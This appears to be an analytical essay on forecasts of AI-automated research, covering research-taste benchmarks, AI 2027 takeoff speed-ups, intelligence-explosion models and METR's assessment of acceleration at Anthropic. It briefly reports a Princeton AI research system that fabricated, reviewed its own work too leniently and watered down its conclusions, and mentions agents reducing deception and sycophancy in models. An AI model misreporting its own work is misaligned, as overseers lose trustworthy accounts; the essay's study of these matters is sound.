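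The transcripts showed a weakness that the second imaginary team did not have. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

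Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' chosen submissions with the published literature. It classed none of them as containing a newly invented component, and found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. None of the human submissions contained one either. About 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe, and the remaining 8% changed the structure of a known method. The tasks evidently reward skilful recombination, so the results don't show whether AI can have new ideas, or whether humans or models would do better on a problem that needs them.

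The tasks also come with a fast and accurate score, which researchers at the frontier often don't have. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the score and how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although with only four tasks either drop could be chance. The experts they were compared with also had an advantage, because they could see the score. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data resembling what it guessed the hidden data to be, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, a method that often predicted the real score badly.

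Hiding the score halved the multiplier, a smaller loss than one might expect if AI succeeds mainly where it can check its work. At the recent rate of doubling, three months of progress would make up for it. But the hidden-score versions still told the model what it was supposed to achieve, and only took away its means of checking whether it had.

Models are improving much more slowly at another part of taste, predicting an experiment's result before running it. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested this as one of several training exercises, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on 1,173 such predictions. The models have closed about half the gap between always repeating the previous score and perfect forecasting, which would still miss by a little because results are noisy. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap only in October 2030. If that is right, models can find good experiments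 efficiently while still having a limited idea of what each one will show, because quick trial and error would make up for much of their weakness at prediction.

### Judging what is worth doing

Opus 4.8 came close to the experts in TasteVal but did badly when it had to run a whole research project. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton gave an AI system built around Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. For each, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do the research and write it up. The original authors scored the AI's papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article.

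The engineering went surprisingly well. The system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, reviewed the literature competently and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when a method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and scaled back its conclusions until they meant very little. It left much of its time and compute unused, which is a failure of persistence more than of taste. Some outside experts thought tighter controls on the system could solve part of the problem. Two papers are a tiny sample, and scientists may grade a rival answer to their own question harshly, but these marks are still far below parity.

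*TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, isolates judgement even more completely, because nobody runs experiments and the model only has to say which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig, Joren and Benton kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

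The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance, and the others are not. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two were near chance and one was below it.

Some of the errors had little to do with research. Models changed their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

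The 77% figure makes the human standard look stronger than it is. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. No one carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. TASTE therefore shows that models do not share experts' clearest preferences, but it does not show whether those preferences pick out the better research.

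The gap between the two benchmarks makes sense because only TasteVal gives the model feedback. A model testing a bad hunch in TasteVal uses a few hours of chip time, then sees the score and can choose a better experiment. In TASTE, it has to judge from a description alone and never sees a result. TasteVal's designers had also decided in advance what counted as success, whereas much of the TASTE researchers' judgment was about whether a question was worth answering at all.

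AI does well at safety research when there is something to measure, so safety research isn't the cause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes another August 2026 trial, in which AI agents worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

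frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, discusses this kind of problem under the name "number-go-up tasks". People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to turn into a number at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The agents at Anthropic had ten failures that someone had already picked out and learned to measure. A scientist who first suspected that models deceive people, and worked out how to detect it, had done a different part of the job.

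The same division shows up in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Another benchmark seems to give the opposite result. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The benchmark measures resemblance to what people went on to do, so a brilliant approach that nobody tried in 2026 would count as a miss. A field's general direction is also much easier to foresee than a particular method, so the gap may not mean that models judge questions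 better than methods.

This is also a reason for caution about the exercise in which an AI has to name recent breakthroughs, because an AI could become very good at it by learning which topics are fashionable.

Models may nevertheless learn more than fashion from records of human decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked eleven leading models to rate research pitches in management, and the models barely beat chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions showed judgement that both the leading models and human experts lacked. If the same holds in AI research, part of what looks like a deep lack of taste is a lack of suitable examples, which a company could supply from its records of which projects it approved and how they turned out. That would favour the cheapest of Kokotajlo and Lifland's training cases. However,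 a journal's decision is only an opinion about a paper's worth, and a model trained on such opinions may also learn the editors' blind spots.

### Later, together or first

The evidence is mixed on whether coding and taste are one general ability. METR's simpler model does not distinguish between them, and the AI Futures Project links the rates at which they improve. TasteVal partly supports treating them as one. The multiplier rose with models' general capability, and Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet have trained for experimental taste directly. However, if all of taste improved with general ability, scores on TASTE should have risen too. The models in the November rerun were newer than the best one from August, but they did worse. A benchmark of 92 pairs could miss a small improvement, but it would be unlikely to miss one close to the eightfold rise that three doublings in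 nine months would bring.

Where results are quick to check, AI may well acquire some research taste before all of coding is automated. Opus 5.5 chose small experiments more efficiently than good experts when Anthropic still described its latest models as well below its human engineers. An AI can use thousands of quick results to improve its choice of experiments, but it gets no such help in deciding how to organise a large program so that people can still understand it in five years. That part of coding could easily be automated after much of experiment selection.

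The best argument that taste will come later is that models were weak at choosing problems, both in TASTE and in Hall and Myers's comparison. The Princeton system was weak at a closely related skill, knowing when to abandon a line of work. A SAR needs all of these abilities, so its arrival date depends on whichever develops last. There is less evidence on problem choice than on experiment design, and nearly all of it uses human opinion as the standard. A better test would let AI and human scientists each choose their own problems, carry out both sets of projects with equal resources, and compare the results a year or two later, although the models would be out of date by then.

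The measurements so far make it less likely that the first superhuman coder will have the taste of a 25th-percentile scientist in all areas of research. It will probably design small experiments better than nearly anyone at the company but still need people to tell it which questions matter. The researchers Owen interviewed spent little of their time on hypotheses and planning, so a few good scientists could perhaps direct a very large number of AI agents. The company would then have automated almost all of its research work without having a superhuman AI researcher, which by definition would do those scientists' work too.

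The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a SAR in 2027 would require AI to go from roughly guessing which proposals experts prefer to choosing problems as well as the best researcher alive in little more than a year. TasteVal shows that one part of taste can improve that fast when there is a score to learn from, but no one has yet shown this for a part that lacks such a score.

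## How quickly each milestone is expected to follow the last

In the takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland put only months between the milestones because they expect AI to do most of the research by then. They estimate each gap by taking the time humans would need without AI and dividing it by how many times faster AI makes the research. If humans would need four years and AI made software research ten times as fast, the gap would last about five months.

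AI keeps improving during the gap, so the speed-up rises from its value at the earlier milestone, $a$, to its value at the later one, $b$. Suppose it grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work. For a human-only time of $T$ years, the gap in calendar years is then

$$t = \frac{T}{a} \times \frac{1 - a/b}{\ln(b/a)}$$

The first term is how long the gap would last if the speed-up never rose above $a$. The second is a fraction below 1 that accounts for the rise. This formula simplifies the supplement's simulation, which draws $T$ from a wide range of values.

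### Where the speed-ups come from

In the supplement, the speed-up is 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments would still take time to run and people would have to discuss the results. To estimate the overall gain, they listed what a company could do with nearly instant coding and guessed a range for each item. They later extended the list for the superhuman AI researcher.

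| Source of the gain | From the SC | Further gain from the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the most urgent project all the chips | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
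| Better choices from more thinking | – | 2 to 8 |
| Better choices from greater skill | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Combined | 5.8 | 417, including 5 from the SC |

The gain in the first row comes from using chips that would otherwise be idle until code was ready. If a company today gave its best team all its chips instead of a fifth of them, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote code for the next experiment. With nearly instant coding, the same change could make the team almost five times as fast.

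The supplement rounds 5.8 down to 5. For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), it rejects an estimate of 417 (90% range of 130 to 1,900) because the number "feels too high", and relies on two other estimates.

One estimate of the speedup in research starts from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since research at the leading companies needs more chips, and extended it to 22% for a thirtieth of the chips. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the chips for each hour of her own time, so she makes progress 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the company's best, and by roughly a half because the researchers would share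 blind spots, which gave an overall speedup of 26 times.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the poll. Extending the original 60% in the same way would give a speed-up of roughly 50. One of the six researchers answered 20%, which would give roughly 10.

The other estimate uses interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked how much faster AI would progress if the company had 30 copies of each employee, all working at 30 times normal speed. Answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the copies would speed up only software, which accounted for about half of all progress. They then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 as before and got 24.

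They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, and settled on 25. But the 2.5 in both comes from their survey of eight friends, so an error in that survey would shift both results.

The interviews also cast doubt on the SC's speed-up of 5, which was estimated entirely from a list of separate gains. When the same five employees estimated such gains one by one, their answers multiplied to 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of 5. If the SC's list overstates its speed-up by the same factor, the true figure is about 2.

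Even less evidence supports the last two speed-ups. Respondents in the survey of friends estimated that a company of top researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers through better experiment selection alone. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. The jump from a SIAR to superintelligence is a little larger than the jump from a SAR to a SIAR, which would multiply the speed-up by about 18. The supplement uses 8 instead to allow for diminishing returns, which gives a speed-up of 2,000.

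### The gaps worked out

The human-only time from SC to SAR is about 4 years, unless the SC is already a SAR. To estimate the gap from SAR to SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI matches a median company researcher after about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace and becomes a SAR after 5 more, which increases the total by 50%. The step to SIAR is twice as large, so the total must increase by 50% two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the step from median researcher to SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years. They use similar reasoning to estimate 95 years for the step from SIAR to ASI.

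The table applies the formula to these times, first with the published speed-ups and then with some alternatives. All gaps are in years.

| Speed-ups at SC, SAR, SIAR and ASI | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 25, 250, 2,000 (published) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 2, 5, 250, 2,000 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 5, 25, 250, 250 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
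| 5, 25, 25, 25 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The formula comes close to the simulation's medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The simulated median gap from SC to SAR is shorter mainly because 15% of the simulated histories have no gap between the two.

Most of each gap passes before the speed-up has risen much. Between SC and SAR, the first half of the work takes about 70% of the time, so the starting speed-up affects the length of the gap much more than the final one. If the supplement had kept 417 as the SAR speed-up, this gap would have shrunk only from about five months to two. Lowering the first two speed-ups to 2 and 5 lengthens it to 16 months.

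The stage in which human scientists direct AI coders would look very different at each end of that range. Five months is about enough for one large training run. In 16 months, a company could reorganise its research around the new coders, and its rivals could catch up.

The last row shows how much the forecast's timing depends on AI becoming a better researcher than any human. If the speed-up stayed at 25, superintelligence would arrive about five years after the SC, and other developments that *AI 2027* leaves little time for, such as new chip factories, would start to matter.

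### When software progress feeds on itself

The 2025 method requires a separate guess for each speed-up, while the model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 calculates the speed-ups from AI's coding ability, its research taste and the supply of chips. The model's fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste makes progress accelerate without more chips or better coding.

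Progress accelerates if one quantity, $M$, is greater than another, $\beta$. $M$ is the number of times the value of AI's research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the number of times research effort has to double, each time software efficiency doubles, to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

Suppose a company finds algorithms that halve the compute needed to train a model, which doubles the company's effective compute on the same chips. If $\beta$ is 1, the next halving takes twice as much research effort. If $M$ is 2, a model trained with the new algorithms chooses experiments that are four times as valuable. That more than offsets the extra effort, so the next halving comes sooner. If $M$ is 0.8, the experiments are only 1.7 times as valuable, and the next halving takes longer than the last.

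In general, each doubling of the research speed-up takes

$$2^{\beta/M - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. This comes to 0.71 when $M$ is 2 and 1.19 when $M$ is 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take about 15 months in the accelerating case and 32 in the slowing one.

These examples are close to the AI Futures Project's two forecasts. With the median settings of *AI 2027*, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the December model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, although doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

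Takeoff can still be fairly quick in the median case, because the supply of chips keeps growing and better coding helps a little. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the automated coder (AC) to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out two effects. AI could also speed up the design and production of chips, and a company with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

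In August 2026 Lifland also raised his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and of how far the best researchers outperform the median. He did so because of early results from the TasteVal benchmark, on which Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as human experts. Together the two changes raise $M$ by about a sixth, but in December's median case it would have to rise by about a quarter to reach $\beta$.

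### Retraining and the length of each loop

The same August update corrected an omission that had made takeoff look too fast. In the earlier version of the model, a better algorithm improved the company's best AI immediately, although the company would first have to train a new AI with it. The AI Futures Project now simulates that training, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected that the model still left out other steps that must happen one after another. He gave a 25% chance that such steps would make the time from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) at least six months.

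*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a more general reason why this delay matters. Ord calls the time from one AI to its improved successor the *generation time*. Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, which allows growth to reach infinity on a definite date. No one expects this literally, but modellers use such curves to describe the growth leading up to that date. Ord proves that if generation time has a minimum, however short, growth of this kind is impossible, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

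He illustrates the importance of generation time with an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose a new generation of chips always takes at least three months to make. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. From then on, computers become 16 times faster each year, but that rate no longer rises.

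Ord considers a similar course plausible for AI. Progress would speed up while machines replaced people in the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off as AI approached some limit. He adds that some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that organises its own work, but he expects these improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

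Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that large training runs can take three months or more. The 0.16 years between SIAR and ASI in *AI 2027* are only 58 days, too short for a new run of that length. In the scenario, one model, Agent-5, reaches both milestones, so no new run is needed, but Agent-5 has to keep improving after its main training. Chan and colleagues list this kind of improvement and more efficient training as possible ways around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far either can go. The final gap in *AI 2027* therefore depends on a method that nobody has yet shown to work at anything like that scale.

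### Too few chips for too many researchers

Some critics argue that the speed-ups are too high because automated researchers would have to share the chips that people use now. Work that AI does not speed up also limits the overall gain. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that, on the strictest assumptions, instant coding can at most double the output of researchers who spend half their time coding.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that such a limit applies to how many experiments a company can do, not to how good they are. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, saving the other half could only double their speed, but better experiments could still make progress much more than twice as fast. This is a good defence of the SAR's speed-up but a much weaker defence of the SC's, because an SC need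 not be any better than people at choosing experiments. Most of the SC's speed-up has to come from using chips more efficiently.

Automated research would also be held back if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose an idea counts as tested only after a run a tenth the size of the company's biggest. Even with a million automated researchers, the company could then run only the same few tests however efficient its algorithms become, because it will use any efficiency gain to train a better model, and the tests will have to grow to match. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion under these conditions. They don't know whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments can miss what works at large scale, but researchers already predict some results from very small models, and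 automated researchers might get better at it.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* makes the optimistic argument that an AI with enough taste could infer everything it needs for the next design from experiments that people have already done. If each doubling of taste then took less time than the last, taste would improve faster and faster on its own, which is the same idea as the taste-only singularity.

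So far, AI's taste in choosing experiments seems to depend on fast feedback. In TasteVal, the best models did well by quickly trying things on a single chip, but they improved only slowly at predicting results in advance. This kind of taste makes each chip more productive, but a company still needs chips, and the taste would help least with the large, slow experiments that are in shortest supply.

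### Ideas that get harder to find

The human-only times are meant to account for the easiest improvements being found first. In the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland made this adjustment by intuition for the step from SC to SAR and with a formula for the later steps. The AI Futures Project later found that its other 2025 model, which forecast when the SC would arrive, had not made the adjustment properly.

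In that model, if AI permanently doubled the effect of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. A company whose growing staff doubled software efficiency every year would then double it every six months. But the company would also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. With $\beta$ at 1, its progress would speed up at first and then fall back to one doubling a year, leaving it about a year ahead of where it would have been. For progress to stay faster, the AI's help would have to keep growing.

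The value of AI's research labour grows fast enough only if the returns to research, $r$, are above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles that value. In the December model, taste contributes $M/\beta$ to $r$, which allows a rough comparison with other estimates.

| Estimate | Returns, $r$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | About 4, falling later | Their guess at the time from median researcher to SAR |
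| Tom Davidson, as they report | 2 in 2022, later 1.2 | Past gains in efficiency, adjusted for new abilities |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | About 0.8 in the median case | Taste alone, worked out from doublings that take 20% longer |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.9 | Past progress in three areas of AI research |

The supplement's figure is the highest by a wide margin. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend it by pointing out that most other estimates measure how much less compute is now needed to match an old result. They think these estimates miss the value of reaching a level that older methods could not have reached with any amount of compute. As a comparison, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Their argument is a fair reason to think the measured figures are too low, but it does not show that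 the right figure is 4.

The estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 come from a study by Ho and Whitfill. Chan and colleagues worked out what these returns would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They averaged the results for the three areas and assumed that software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

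This is slower than *AI 2027*, where the speed-up goes from 25 to 250 in under four months, but it would still be a drastic change. It is also very uncertain, because in two of the three areas the 90% range for $r$ extends well below 1, where progress would fade. Chan and colleagues add that the number of chips also grew during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the estimates too low.

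Most of these models also treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI has to become more *capable*, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks, and at the same time more *efficient*, so that a fixed number of chips can do more work on the tasks it has already taken over.

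Both kinds of improvement are needed. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, huge numbers of automated researchers sit idle while people do the work AI can't. Efficiency also has to improve as AI learns new tasks, because otherwise the company has to spread the same chips ever more thinly across them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research separately for capability and efficiency. His estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while his estimate for efficiency is only 1.07. Both 95% ranges include values below 1. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. His model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so its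 results don't resolve the objection about scarce chips. Including those chips could only make an explosion harder.

His result does not fit well with how *AI 2027* describes takeoff. The scenario's milestones are mostly levels of ability, and they follow one another quickly because each AI is much better than the last. If efficiency is the limiting factor, a company might have an AI that can do nearly every research task well before it can afford to run enough copies to transform its research.

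### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

None of these estimates is based on evidence from a company where AI has already sped up research substantially. The closest evidence comes from METR (2026), which reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and found the report's argument about automated research inadequate. The report's staff survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

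On 5 November 2026, METR published its own assessment, based on access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. According to METR, Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

The doubling is not directly comparable with the supplement's speed-ups, which count only software progress. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up within that doubling. If software supplies half of all progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 2.4 is a little over halfway from no speed-up to the 5-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* expects from a superhuman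 coder. A speed-up of only 2 from a superhuman coder therefore looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic appears to have exceeded that while its models still fell short of its human engineers.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this comparison. AI improves fastest at well-specified tasks, so progress on the judgement that a SAR needs may have sped up less. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help others accelerate.

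Even if the figure of 2.4 is accurate, it doesn't settle the main question about the later gaps, which is whether acceleration will sustain itself. A company whose coders have better tools can work 2.4 times as fast and stay at that speed for years. Acceleration sustains itself only if the improvements found at that speed raise the speed again, by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding more. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains from automation had not yet reached that point but were probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They say that to settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

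Anthropic's position changed in the same month as METR's assessment. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement deserves some weight, because Anthropic can see the evidence that it removed from METR's report. But it is partly a forecast, and the company has not published the calculation behind it, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the next speed-up will be 5 or how soon it will come.

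## From AI research to every cognitive task

All the speed-ups in the takeoff supplement describe AI research, but the last milestone in *AI 2027* covers every cognitive task. An AI that improves AI software 250 times as fast as people do might still be mediocre at legal work. The scenario ends in superintelligence only if AI that is far better than humans at AI research also becomes far better at nearly every other job.

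### SIAR, TED-AI and ASI

An AI that outclasses every machine learning researcher is a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), because that milestone depends only on AI research. The best diagnosticians might still spot rare diseases that it misses, and the most experienced union negotiators might still get better deals in pay talks.

An AI that far surpasses the best AI researchers becomes a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) once it also matches the best diagnosticians, the best negotiators and the top experts in virtually every other field. To be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), it would have to surpass all these experts by as much as it surpasses the researchers. None of the three milestones requires physical ability. A TED-AI could tell a surgeon where a tumour is and how best to reach it without being able to pick up a scalpel.

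The AI Futures Project measures "far behind" in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone stands from the middle of a group. If $s$ is a researcher's position on that scale, an AI becomes a SIAR when

$$s_{\text{SIAR}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

In a company of 160 researchers, the best one is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the median. A SIAR would exceed the best researcher by twice that gap, putting it 7.5 standard deviations above the median. If research skill followed a bell curve, about one person in 30 trillion would be that good. ASI must exceed the best human by twice the corresponding gap at virtually every task, with the gap measured from the median professional. Because some professions are much more selective than others, the model defines the median professional as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who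 takes the SAT, the American college entrance exam, were trained for the job.

The group also has a practical test for the two general milestones. A TED-AI could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. An ASI could do the same at its far higher standard.

The 5% that the TED-AI test leaves out could include all of AI research, because AI researchers make up much less than 5% of remote workers. An AI could therefore pass the test while being useless at AI research, which would reverse the usual order of the milestones on a technicality. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that the test is weaker than intended, so when he forecasts TED-AI, he also requires the AI to beat human experts in any reasonably important field of research, excluding physical work.

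### How Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at 95 years

In the 2025 supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people without AI help would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They measured the distance in jumps, with one jump equal to the distance from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a SIAR.

Part of the distance lies within AI research itself, where ASI has to meet a higher standard. A SIAR has to beat the best human by twice the gap, $g$, between the best and the median researcher at one company. ASI also has to beat the best human by twice a gap, but this gap is measured from the median of the whole profession, who is weaker than the company's median. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that this person resembles the company's worst researcher, who might be as far below the company's median as the best is above it. The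 profession's gap would then be $2g$, and ASI would have to be $4g$ above the best human, compared with $2g$ for a SIAR. The difference of $2g$ is one jump. They used slightly less than one jump, since the profession's median is probably a little better than the company's worst researcher.

For the move from AI research to every other field, they added about half a jump. That made 1.25 jumps in all, which they raised to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research. (They wrote that they expected returns to rise, but a larger number makes sense only if returns fall, as they assume a few paragraphs later.)

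By their accounting, reaching a SIAR takes about 34 human-only years of research in total, and each jump multiplies the total by 2.25. The remaining time is therefore

$$34 \times 2.25^{1.5} - 34 \approx 81 \text{ years}$$

Their simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of 95 years and an 80% range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The range is so wide because the number of jumps is an exponent in the formula, and they considered anything from 0.3 to 7.5 jumps plausible. The formula gives 9 years for 0.3 jumps and about 15,000 years for 7.5. Uncertainty about the earlier milestones widens the range further. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper end was probably too high, though they could conceive of software progress slowing that much if a company never got more training compute.

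The half jump is the most important of these numbers for the order of milestones, because nothing else in the estimate covers fields other than AI research. If AI made that half jump first, it would take 17 human-only years, since $2.25^{0.5}$ is 1.5 and half of 34 is 17. At a speed-up of 250, this comes to 25 days for medicine, law, diplomacy and the rest of human expertise. The only support for the half jump is a judgement that many research skills would transfer to other fields, especially if the AI's training had aimed at general skills.

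Assuming more than half a jump wouldn't by itself change the forecast much. If breadth took two whole jumps, people would need 138 years, and an AI with a speed-up of 250 would still need less than seven months. Whether the speed-up applies at all matters far more. It describes how fast AI improves software, and extending it to medicine requires evidence that an AI can learn medicine at the same accelerated pace.

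The AI Futures Project's later model estimates general ability from research ability, using a conversion the group admits is very rough, so it does not settle this question. When the group's forecasters moved their dates for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, their dates for TED-AI moved by about the same amount. The TED-AI dates are therefore mostly forecasts about AI research, with an allowance added for other cognitive tasks.

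### How a researcher could master other fields

The case for putting research first requires a SIAR to know how to make an AI that learns medicine, either by finding a better learning algorithm or by building better training, but the SIAR doesn't need to know any medicine itself. Aschenbrenner's claim that only AI research needs automating relies on the same idea.

A SIAR could train a diagnostician by collecting the records of patients whose illnesses doctors later confirmed, hiding the confirmed diagnoses, and having an AI order tests and commit to a diagnosis. It could train a negotiator by having thousands of copies of an AI bargain with one another. Existing companies can do both, but a SIAR would presumably design the exercises better and need fewer of them.

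Kokotajlo sees two weaknesses of present AI as plausible obstacles. Models are poor at learning continually on the job, and they need far more examples than people do. In December 2025 he wrote that he would not be very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the way to human level. But he doubted that automating AI research would require solving either problem. He thought a company could pool what all its deployed copies learn, retrain its models often and quickly build new exercises, and that AI would soon find the missing methods once it was doing the research.

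If he is right, there is a good reason for AI research to come early. An AI company can make up for slow learning with a huge number of attempts, because most attempts use only some chip time. A hospital can't do this, because the AI would misdiagnose too many patients while it learned.

Greenblatt thinks, from experience, that taste does not currently carry over well from one field to another, which counts against part of the argument. If he is right, superb judgement about experiments would not bring superb judgement about patients. An AI could still build medical training from scratch, but that would probably take longer than the transfer of skills that Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on for their half jump.

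In some fields, it also takes a long time to find out whether a decision was right. A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, but each example takes as long as before. To find out whether a new treatment stops a cancer from returning within five years, even a perfect learner has to wait five years or find patients who were treated that long ago. *AI 2027* allows only weeks between SIAR and ASI. An AI would have to learn anything that takes longer than that from existing records or from simulations, and a simulation of a disease is only as good as what people already know about it. Negotiation has a similar problem. An AI that practices by bargaining with copies of itself learns to beat those copies, and it takes years to find out whether a real agreement will hold.

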